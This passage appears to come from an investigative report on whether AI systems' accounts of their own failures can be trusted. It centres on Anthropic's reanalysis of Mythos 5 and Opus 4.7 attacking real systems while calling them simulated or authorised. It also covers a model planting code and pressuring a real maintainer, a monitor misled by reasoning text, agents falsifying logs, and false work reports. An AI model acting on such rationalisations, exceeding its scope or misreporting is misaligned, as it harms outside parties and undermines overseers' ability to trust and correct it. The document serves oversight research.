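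Anthropic's researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize signs of a real system. They showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, one at a time and without anything that came before, and asked whether the result was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system.

In its original reasoning, Mythos 5 had clearly done so only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72% and ignored the question in the other 27%.

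The gap between 79% and 1% somewhat overstates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model was working on a task and didn't have to address the matter. The copies also lacked the information that Anthropic had told the original model it was offline. A model told this by a reliable source should need more evidence to conclude otherwise.

But a prior assurance should count for less as evidence against it builds up. Suppose Anthropic's prompt made a simulation 100 times as likely as the real internet, and each new clue was twice as likely to turn up on the real internet as in a simulation. One clue would reduce the odds of a simulation to 50 to 1, and seven independent clues would reduce them by a factor of 128, making the real internet slightly more likely. In practice, clues overlap, and a good simulation would reproduce many of them, as Anthropic had pointed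 out in July. Even so, the evidence should have made Mythos 5 less certain that it was in a simulation as the session went on.

Mythos 5 became more certain that it was in a simulation as the run went on. The researchers cut the transcript off at many different points and inserted a message from a human asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, shortly after it committed to uploading the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero around action 1,400, when the model published the package.

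These answers are same-conversation accounts because the model could see the record, although nobody asked during the original run. The method has a great advantage over how Lemkin and Crane questioned their agents, because the researchers could return to the same moment as often as they liked and change one thing about the question.

The model's answers also depended heavily on the text it was reading. The software twice replaced the conversation with a summary. After the first replacement, admissions of possible harm dropped to almost nothing. After the second, they jumped to about 40%, then settled around 30%. The machines at the other end of the connection were real throughout, so the wording of the summaries probably caused these changes.

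### Answers that changed with the question

When Anthropic's researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds such concerns back when writing to people.

That may be right, but a model that has learned from human writing might also infer from a promise of privacy that a confession is expected, much as a frightened user's question prompts bad news. Even in the private notes, nearly three-quarters of the answers contained no admission.

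In another comparison, with an even weaker result, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers right after a dangerous action and 17% after a harmless one. Anthropic considers this only slight evidence that the model was excusing what it had just done.

When Mythos 5 admitted that it might be doing harm, usually by giving it about a 10% chance, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

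In one example, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researcher pointed out that it had promised not to take this step against a real target, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%, or less. It had learned nothing new about the target between the two answers. Anthropic concludes that when two answers contradict each other like this, at least one cannot be an honest report of what the model believed.

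By contrast, Lemkin's Replit agent had agreed under questioning that it had destroyed backups that still existed. Both models may have been writing a next sentence that fit their situation. The Replit agent's work had stopped, and an angry user was demanding an explanation. Mythos 5 was in the middle of a task, and could make its admission consistent with its behavior either by stopping or by retracting the admission.

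### Changing what Mythos 5 saw

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, stronger evidence that the internet was real should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by resampling from two points, one where the model was still exploring and one where it was about to commit to uploading the package. The researchers edited the preceding text to give clearer evidence of a real or a fake system, for instance by adding real or fake certificate details, and let the model continue for five turns.

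At the second point, evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model continued to act outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs, whichever evidence it saw. At the earlier point, it continued in roughly 74% to 89% of runs, and the evidence had no clear effect. In one run, the model wrote that it was looking at either the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

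When the researchers then asked about real-world impact, Mythos 5 acknowledged it in 17% of runs with evidence that the environment was real, 10% of unedited runs and 3% of runs with evidence that it was fake. The margins of error on the first two figures overlap, so the effect of the evidence on the model's answers is less certain than the effect on its reasoning.

Mythos 5 stopped uploading the package by the original route only when the researchers added an unambiguous line to the tool output, which said that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation. With that line, it never used the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

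This result partly supports the July explanation, because the model did treat a definitely real target differently from a possibly real one. But a serious possibility that the target was real was reason enough to stop, and Mythos 5 went ahead. By Anthropic's account, it never ran a systematic test to find out whether the target was real.

Mythos 5 also seems to have kept going partly out of habit. The researchers inserted a message from the user stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this reminder was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, it stopped immediately in 90% of runs. When it had taken one turn since the reminder, it stopped in 55% of runs, and after three turns it stopped in 40%. Without a reminder it never stopped. Lemkin had similarly found that he had to keep repeating his rules to the Replit agent.

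Anthropic acknowledges that some of the model's behavior in these experiments may have been mere continuation, because the model resumed a transcript in which it was already misbehaving. In a separate set of 150 simulated exercises that started from the beginning, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every run with such an action, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. Because the exercises were in fact simulated, they reveal little about how well any of the models can tell a simulation from a real situation.

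### The model that conceded its bias

The internal research model appeared more careful. After its practice target shut down, it spent roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) deliberating and running tests to determine whether the internet it could reach was real. It then concluded that it was using a complete replica of the internet.

The evidence Claude received was mixed. Security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back implausibly fast. A separate copy of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged that 66% of the pieces pointed to the real internet. In the original reasoning, Claude had read 31% that way, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, Claude reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the original mistake was not a chance result.

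Late in the run, the model recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. Anthropic found this encouraging in July and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately, since the research model was the newest of the three. But when researchers resampled from that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs. The original decision was apparently mostly luck rather than good judgment, although a model with a small chance of stopping at every step might still stop eventually.

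The researchers could control whether the model backed off by writing the first words of its reasoning. It backed off every time when they wrote that the situation was real, and never when they wrote that the internet was simulated. The reasoning text therefore affected what this model did next, rather than only describing decisions it had already made.

The research model also criticized itself much more readily than Mythos 5 did. The researchers told it that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of reality, and asked whether that was biased. It conceded this at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. In 28%, it then concluded that the internet was real after all. In one answer, it said it had caught itself doing "motivated reasoning" in at least two places.

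That question was so leading that a model inclined to please would have agreed whether or not it was true. However, Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23% of answers when asked about it at the key step of its own transcript, so an accusing question does not automatically produce a confession. The research model's concession also matches the result of the test on separate copies, which did not depend on the model's opinion of itself.

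But the model could concede a bias and still act the same way. When asked whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that a target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it continued with the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

The model behaved much better in another experiment, in which the researchers told it that it could end the task with a command if the environment had failed, provided it gave a good reason. It gave up in every run within four turns of finding its target gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up in January 2026, in a fourth incident that Anthropic found only in August. That model had accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried eight times to abandon the test, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept it running, and it eventually broke into an outsider's machine. It never called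 its environment simulated, but it consistently assumed that the machines it attacked were part of the exercise.

### The model that recognized a real company

Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users. It attacked the site anyway, without arguing that the internet was simulated, because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It based this assumption on the site being reachable from the test network and sharing a name with the fictional target.

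When questioned later, Opus 4.7 said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authorization. When the researchers then asked who had given that authorization, and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded in every case that its actions were not permitted. In one exchange, it first put the probability that it was authorized at 95%. After the follow-up question, it listed things it should not have done, including deleting what was probably a real user's account.

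The resampling supports Opus 4.7's explanation. In unedited replays, it accessed the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed an established business made almost no difference (about 67%), as expected if the model already thought the company was real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and most of that access was only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

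Opus 4.7 said it acted because it had permission. It did not have permission, but its explanation was fairly accurate about what drove its actions. The same kind of test gave much less support to Mythos 5's explanation, because the model kept acting at the same rate when it no longer sounded sure that the target was simulated.

None of this makes Opus 4.7's attack more excusable. The model questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays, and Anthropic had described the model's intrusion in July as the one with the most serious impact.

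### Inside the models

Anthropic also looked inside Mythos 5 for signs of unstated doubt about what it wrote. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns a model's internal numbers at a given moment into a paragraph of English. Another, the template lens, measures how closely those numbers resemble the ones that usually come before a particular word.

The sentences that called the environment simulated contained no hedges like "perhaps" and "probably", but the template lens detected traces of such words at 11.6% of positions in them, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation. For example, while the model was filling in a payment form that it called simulated, the description mentioned a real checkout page.

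The evidence was weaker in the answers to follow-up questions. The researchers examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its environment was simulated and its actions were harmless. In 103 of them (4%), the autoencoder repeatedly produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that these phrases may only describe the content of the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing.

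Like the chatbots in earlier cases, the autoencoder can confabulate. It describes a hidden process in fluent English, and nobody can observe that process directly to check the description. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own and says they only weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

### The same excuse in a British test

The incident that AISI reported in August helps test the theory that Anthropic's prompt had misled Mythos 5, because AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and the system prompt it later published does not say that the model is offline. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to plant malicious code in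 a small software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. It described the maintainer as a "persona" created for the exercise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that run for AISI with simulated tools. Mythos 5's own compaction summary had used words like "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so an assumption from earlier in the session had become part of the record the model worked from. The researchers replaced those words with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the scope of the test and that the consequences would affect real people.

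After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models the researchers compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap between answers and actions remained in just three models, all from Anthropic.

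Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers have such a file because they use Claude. In 12% it cited the date, as it had in Anthropic's test. All the clearly invalid arguments pointed towards a simulation, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability can't explain them.

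The researchers concede that they relied heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers, which are hard to verify. Their replays, like Anthropic's, were simulations. But the count of attacks does not depend on what the models said about themselves.

### Lying, honest error and biased reasoning

The July explanation was that the models had made an honest error. This fits with Anthropic having told the models that they were offline, and with Mythos 5 standing down when it received an unambiguous correction. However, Mythos 5 made the same mistake for AISI without having been told it was offline, grew more confident as evidence against its belief accumulated, and carried on even when it no longer sounded confident.

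If Mythos 5 was lying, it had concluded that the internet was real and wrote the opposite to mislead its readers. The private notes and the interpretability results hint at something like this. But Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and the model never tried to hide what it had done. The unambiguous correction also counts against this theory, because a model that already knew the truth would have learned nothing from the added line. However, the line may have worked by making the excuse impossible to write.

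Biased reasoning lies between the two. The model draws a false conclusion and may in some sense accept it, but more because it suits the task than because the evidence supports it. This fits the one-sided arguments, the withdrawn admissions and the way the same evidence looked different in context. Unlike the agents in earlier cases, which confabulated a reason after the event, Mythos 5 wrote its reasons beforehand, and they may have helped it to carry on.

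The theory is hard to refute because an unnoticed bias and a half-suppressed doubt would produce much the same text. Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The company's July statement that Mythos 5 "believed" it was in a simulation is best treated as unverified.

The source of the bias is also uncertain. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single cause. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model had excused reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that a website or program was simulated. It was right about this, because most training takes place in simulations. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

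Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the version without them more usable, and Anthropic released that one. The company now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 worse. None of this could have appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning, just as the Replit agent could not have reported that Replit had never given it the manual.

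### How far Anthropic still trusts such accounts

The reasoning text that misled Anthropic in July could also mislead an automated monitor the company tested. The monitor, itself a Claude model, reads transcripts afterwards and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the repeated statements about a simulation led it to classify the actions as posing no risk to anyone. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

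With the research model, by contrast, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. Deleting the reasoning would therefore make the monitor miss some cases and catch new ones. Comparing its readings with and without the reasoning would be safer than relying on either.

Anthropic writes that in practice it still trusts chain of thought and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them than interpreting resampling or interpretability results. It acknowledges that both depend on a model knowing why it acted and reporting this honestly.

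In July the company made the mistake of taking what Mythos 5 had written as a description of what the model believed. In September it used the same material differently. It asked the same question at different points, in private and in the open, with and without the surrounding text, and drew its conclusions from how the answers changed. It says it is most confident in comparisons of this kind, because Claude models graded most of the outputs, and a grader that is too strict or too lenient will distort both sides of a comparison about equally.

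METR is conducting an outside check. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to the transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement was to run for eight weeks at first, with an option to extend. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review.

METR had apparently published nothing on the Claude incidents by early December 2026. In October and November it reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on that report, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) is about the automation of AI research. Until METR reports on the incidents, the public has one full transcript, from Mythos 5, and only Anthropic's excerpts from the other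 three models.

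## Which parts of the accounts held up

| Case | Main statement | Kind of account | Later evidence | Verdict | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | xAI had instructed it to accept "white genocide" as real | Fresh, though the instruction may have been in its prompt | xAI confirmed an edit to the prompt | Instruction confirmed; its wording and who ordered it unverified | The edit had bypassed xAI's review |
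| Grok, July 2025 | It never praised Hitler | Fresh | Copies of the posts; xAI's apology | Contradicted | An instruction to match the tone of a thread |
| Replit agent, July 2025 | It deleted the live database, and no rollback could restore it | Same-conversation | Replit confirmed the deletion; the rollback worked | Deletion confirmed; rollback claim contradicted | Testing and live use shared one database |
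| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | It lost the files, probably because `mkdir` failed | Same-conversation | The user found neither the files nor the new folder | Loss confirmed on the user's word; cause unverified | The path in its own `move` command |
| ChatGPT, July 2025 | It failed to interrupt signs of mania | Probably same-conversation | The chats | Confirmed | How OpenAI had trained and tested the model |
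| Grok, August 2025 | X suspended it for its comments on Gaza | Fresh | Musk called the suspension an error | Unverified | It had no access to X's reason |
| Grok, December 2025 | Safeguards had failed and xAI was reviewing them | Written to order, probably with the image or posts about it to draw on | xAI said nothing at the time | Unverified | xAI had chosen to allow sexual material |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | It remembered the user's rule and violated it | Same-conversation, after compaction | Screenshots of the delete commands | Violation confirmed | Compaction may have removed the rule |
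| Cursor agent at PocketOS, April 2026 | It deleted a volume after guessing that only staging would be affected | Same-conversation | Railway confirmed the deletion | Deletion confirmed; guess unverified | It had searched for a token and used it |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Reasoning during the attack; later answers | Outside machines installed its package | Contradicted | Its training may have encouraged the assumption |
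| Claude Opus 4.7, 2026 | The exercise authorized it to attack a real company | Reasoning during the attack; later answers | The company had no part in the exercise | Contradicted | Nobody had given it that permission |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | It had broken something | Probably same-conversation | The developer's post, since deleted | Confirmed only on the developer's word | Which command did the damage |

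Statements about actions held up best. OpenClaw, the Replit agent, Gemini CLI, the Cursor agent and ChatGPT each admitted doing something harmful while at least part of the record was probably still in the context window, and no later evidence contradicts those admissions. Grok's statements were far less accurate in July and August 2025. It denied making posts that people had copied and denied a suspension that users had seen, mostly in conversations that held no record of either.

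Agents were less accurate about work they claimed to have completed. For example, the Replit agent's false test reports contradicted code it had written.

Systems could often repeat an instruction correctly and still misjudge its effect. By Jer Crane's account, the Cursor agent accurately quoted a rule about git commands, then confessed to breaking it with a deletion the rule did not cover. In May 2025, Grok brought up an instruction on the right topic without being asked, then denied having one. Straight Arrow News' *Musk’s Grok giving unsolicited comments about ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* quotes another explanation from Grok, a "misalignment in my training data", which xAI's statement about an edited prompt contradicts.

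Statements about recovery and about other people's decisions were the least reliable. The Replit and Cursor agents each called a data loss permanent, but both customers got their data back. Grok gave more than one answer about why it was suspended, and later evidence supports only its answer that the reason was unclear.

Almost nobody could check the motives that chatbots and agents gave for their failures. "Panicked", "carelessness" and "pure satire" all remain unverified. Anthropic was able to check two claims, but only by rerunning the models with altered evidence. Opus 4.7's claim that it was relying on permission fits how it behaved in those tests, while Mythos 5's claim about a simulation fits poorly.

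### Does accuracy follow what the model could read?

This explanation fits most of the cases. The transcript includes a deletion command but not a backup at another site or a decision by X's staff. The same explanation accounts for why Grok could acknowledge an image in December 2025 after denying its own posts in July.

In several exceptions, the system had the relevant information but still gave a wrong or incomplete account. Gemini CLI said the files had gone to "an unknown location", although its own command named the destination. The Cursor agent didn't mention the token, although it must have appeared in the agent's recent commands. Mythos 5 read genuine security certificates but mistook them for fakes. ChatGPT was an exception of the opposite kind. It correctly said that it had no feature to make users take breaks, although no line in Jacob Irwin's chats would have stated this.

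An AI system with a record of what happened in its context window can describe its failure accurately, but it may still make mistakes. The public cases are too few and too different from one another to show what else affects accuracy, but controlled studies can keep the record the same and count the errors in the accounts.

### Reports on unfinished work

Most agents report on their work when they stop, not in answer to an accusation, and the user then moves on. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested such reports by giving 12 models sets of files to review, in tasks such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files for a task fit in each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to that file had appeared in the agent's tool results.

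Agents still missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The combined share of incomplete runs ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about files they had skipped. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file.

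These results are strong evidence that having the record is not enough for an agent to give an accurate account. But a skipped file is harder to report than a failed command. A failed command leaves an error message in the transcript that the agent can repeat. To find the files it skipped, the agent has to compare the files it opened, which the transcript shows, with the contents of the folder.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, so their percentages do not show how often agents overclaim in everyday use. They also did not question the agents afterwards. The study is therefore more relevant to the Replit agent's false test reports than to its answers about the deletion.

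In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports, sampled from logs of developers' everyday sessions with coding agents, with the commands and results that preceded each one. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. One researcher made the judgments and another verified them.

The team also analyzed claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them. Of the 339 it could classify, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one example, an agent described its fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on the previous version. Only 13 claims, about 4%, misstated whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed. Similarly, agents in the public cases seldom invented a command but often misjudged what a real one had done.

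The same material offers a rough test of confessions. Yang and colleagues started with 395 claims that agents had retracted and used the records to identify a specific fault in 339 of them (86%). The records were not enough to settle the rest. That figure is probably high because earlier researchers had already marked the cases as misreporting, and the study was not designed to measure how often confessions are true. Even so, it suggests that a coding agent that retracts a particular claim usually has good reason to.

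A more capable agent may admit failure less often. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on the same 361 computer tasks. The weaker agent solved 113 and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one solved 290 and never declared failure, although about 19% of its claims of success were false. Two agents are not enough to establish a trend.

### Trained confessions and false ones

In OpenAI's confession experiment, the model rarely failed to confess, but it had been specially trained and had to report on every answer. No developer has said that the systems in the public cases had this training, and users of those systems asked for an explanation only after the damage was visible.

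The effect of such training might extend to other situations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes related work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden goals in adversarial tests. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI said it had reduced false claims by its o3 model through training on impossible tasks and rewards for honest admissions of failure. But the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews, though it isn't clear how much of the o3 training they shared.

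A count of missed confessions also leaves out false ones. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models about traits that nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four of these traits, including self-promotion and making up citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some confessions to making up citations may have been partly true, since language models do this, but that would not explain the gap between models.

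*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals matching nothing the researchers had planted. The details came largely from the question, as in Janelle Shane's test with the giraffe.

### Asking a model why

Researchers can test whether a model gives its real reason only if they know what that reason was. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) supplied the reason themselves. They asked three openly available models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning that told them to leave out an obvious entry, such as Einstein. The models usually left that entry out, though they included it more than 99% of the time when the sentence wasn't inserted.

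The researchers then asked why the entry was missing. When the planted sentence gave hatred of humans as the reason, the models disclosed this in only 1% to 18% of answers, depending on the model. They disclosed milder reasons, such as pseudoscientists having misused Einstein's name, in 14% to 71% of answers. When they didn't disclose the planted reason, the models typically gave a more respectable one, such as wanting to cover different fields.

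The public agents, by contrast, gave reasons that made them look bad, such as panic or incompetence. They were explaining visible damage, often to an angry user, whereas Hao and colleagues asked models a mild question about a list. In both situations, the models seem to have given reasons that fit the conversation.

The experiment is limited because a planted sentence may not work like a model's own reasoning, and all three models are old by the standards of late 2026. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers still asked the question when the entry had stayed in the list. If they did, the true disclosure rates were higher.

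Other work finds that models' stated reasons give some information about how they make decisions. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) edited scenarios in which a model had justified a decision by its expected costs and benefits. The decision changed in the predicted direction in 59% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. But the models' explanations did not mention some edits that had substantially changed their decisions.

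A user might instead ask what would have stopped the agent. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models a similar question: what is the smallest change to an input that would have changed their answer? The models tended to propose changes that were either much larger than necessary or too small to change the answer. An agent's suggestion for preventing the next deletion therefore needs testing, like any other fix.

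Fresh accounts resemble forecasts more than memories, because the model has to work out what it would have done. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well 12 models could predict their own behavior on nine sets of tests, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The predictions were scored by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The models scored 0.04 when given a general description of the situation and 0.24 when shown the exact test questions, but they did about as well (0.28) when asked about AI agents in general. The models also predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for a generic agent.

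Grok's denial that it had praised Hitler fits this pattern. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's own explanations help predict its behavior, but those models were explaining answers they had already given. Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions, so their result applies much less to an agent that can read its own transcript than to a model giving an account without one.

### What introspection could add

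Anthropic's introspection research tests whether a model's self-report depends on its internal state as well as on the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named a planted concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. Plain questions can be much less effective. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), planting a concept raised the probability that a model would answer yes to one from 0.2% to only 0.3%.

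One of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a user asking an agent whether it meant to do something. The researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply, and in the next turn Claude called it an accident. When they also planted the idea of bread in its internal state at an earlier point, Claude accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so Claude's answer must have depended partly on that earlier state.

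Only an agent questioned in the same conversation could, in principle, use such a signal. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that a model may make up further details even when it detects the planted concept correctly. The experiment also concerned a single word, so it doesn't show that an agent could explain why it chose one command after an hour of work.

### How far to trust the later evidence

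Many of the verdicts depend on what a company said. xAI is the only source for the edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. Anthropic ran the experiments on its own models, although the UK AI Security Institute found similar behavior in Mythos 5. Will Stancil's screenshots and Irwin's chats are among the few records from outside the companies that are enough on their own to show whether a statement was true.

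Companies also contradict themselves. On July 11, 2025, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a software update and said the update was independent of the underlying model. The next day, in a post that Maginative quotes, Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Musk may have been describing a broader difficulty than the July 8 failure. If he meant that failure, his explanation and xAI's cannot both be complete. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of the Claude attacks after about six weeks.

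Logs are better evidence, but agents can tamper with them. METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and Greenblatt reports that agents had deliberately falsified parts of more than 7% of them. The investigators found falsified entries that were small experiments and easy to notice, and saw no case of an agent using one to hide a larger act. They could not rule out more skillful tampering, though they would have expected to find some half-successful attempts too if it had occurred.

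The transcripts were also far too long for people to read in full, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch any of them lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. An AI system's account of another system's conduct can evidently go wrong in much the same way as its account of its own.

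METR took no payment for the investigation, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Greenblatt adds that the agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the company's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

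Nobody has reported falsified logs in the other incidents. Still, when an agent has wide access to a computer, its transcript is more convincing if it matches a record the agent could not edit. At PocketOS, Railway corroborated the transcript by confirming that it had received the deletion request.

Even a complete and accurate log may not show why an agent failed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a reader cannot tell from a transcript what caused a failure and what merely happened alongside it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that the best AI judges identify the decisive step in a failed run only about 14% of the time on one standard test. Both papers recommend rerunning the agent with one thing changed.

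Reruns can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points, restored the copies and continued each with a fixed script. When the environment's tools failed at random 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run. At 20%, 20 of them did. The copies had left out the random number generator's current state, and restoring it removed every difference. Two reruns from the same copy can still be compared fairly with each other, which is roughly how Anthropic tested its models' explanations. But the comparison is weaker evidence about the original incident unless someone has checked that the copy behaves as the original did.

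### Which accounts reach the public

These cases became news because something went badly wrong and the system said something quotable about it. Ordinary failures are usually less serious. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 90.5% of them, the agent wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. In about 23% of the episodes, the agent reported its own work inaccurately, and that share grew over time even as problems overall became less frequent.

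Most of those episodes would not interest a reporter, such as when an agent says that a test passed, is told that it did not and fixes the code. Accurate accounts attract even less attention. The Claude user whose agent deleted `main.rs`, identified its mistake and restored the file mentioned the incident only in a forum thread about someone else's loss.

Selecting famous cases probably distorts the four kinds of statement differently. Motives are overrepresented because "I panicked" makes a better headline than a list of commands, and so are spectacular errors, such as denying posts that thousands of people had seen. Companies investigate mainly when the publicity is bad, so statements from less famous incidents are more likely to remain unverified. The number of confirmed and contradicted statements in a dozen famous cases therefore can't be used as an accuracy rate for chatbots in general.

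The larger studies have selection problems too. Tang and colleagues could count a false report only if the developer noticed it and objected, so the real number is presumably higher. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) relied on failures that users chose to describe, and 10.3% of these involved an agent misreporting its own actions. That is less than half the share in the coding sessions, although the two studies defined their categories differently.

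Yang and colleagues found no false or unsupported claims in 63% of the reports in their random sample, the closest available figure to a usable rate. But the sessions came from developers who had agreed to make their logs public, and the reports described routine programming work. The rate may not hold in very different conversations, such as one in which an agent has just deleted a company's database.
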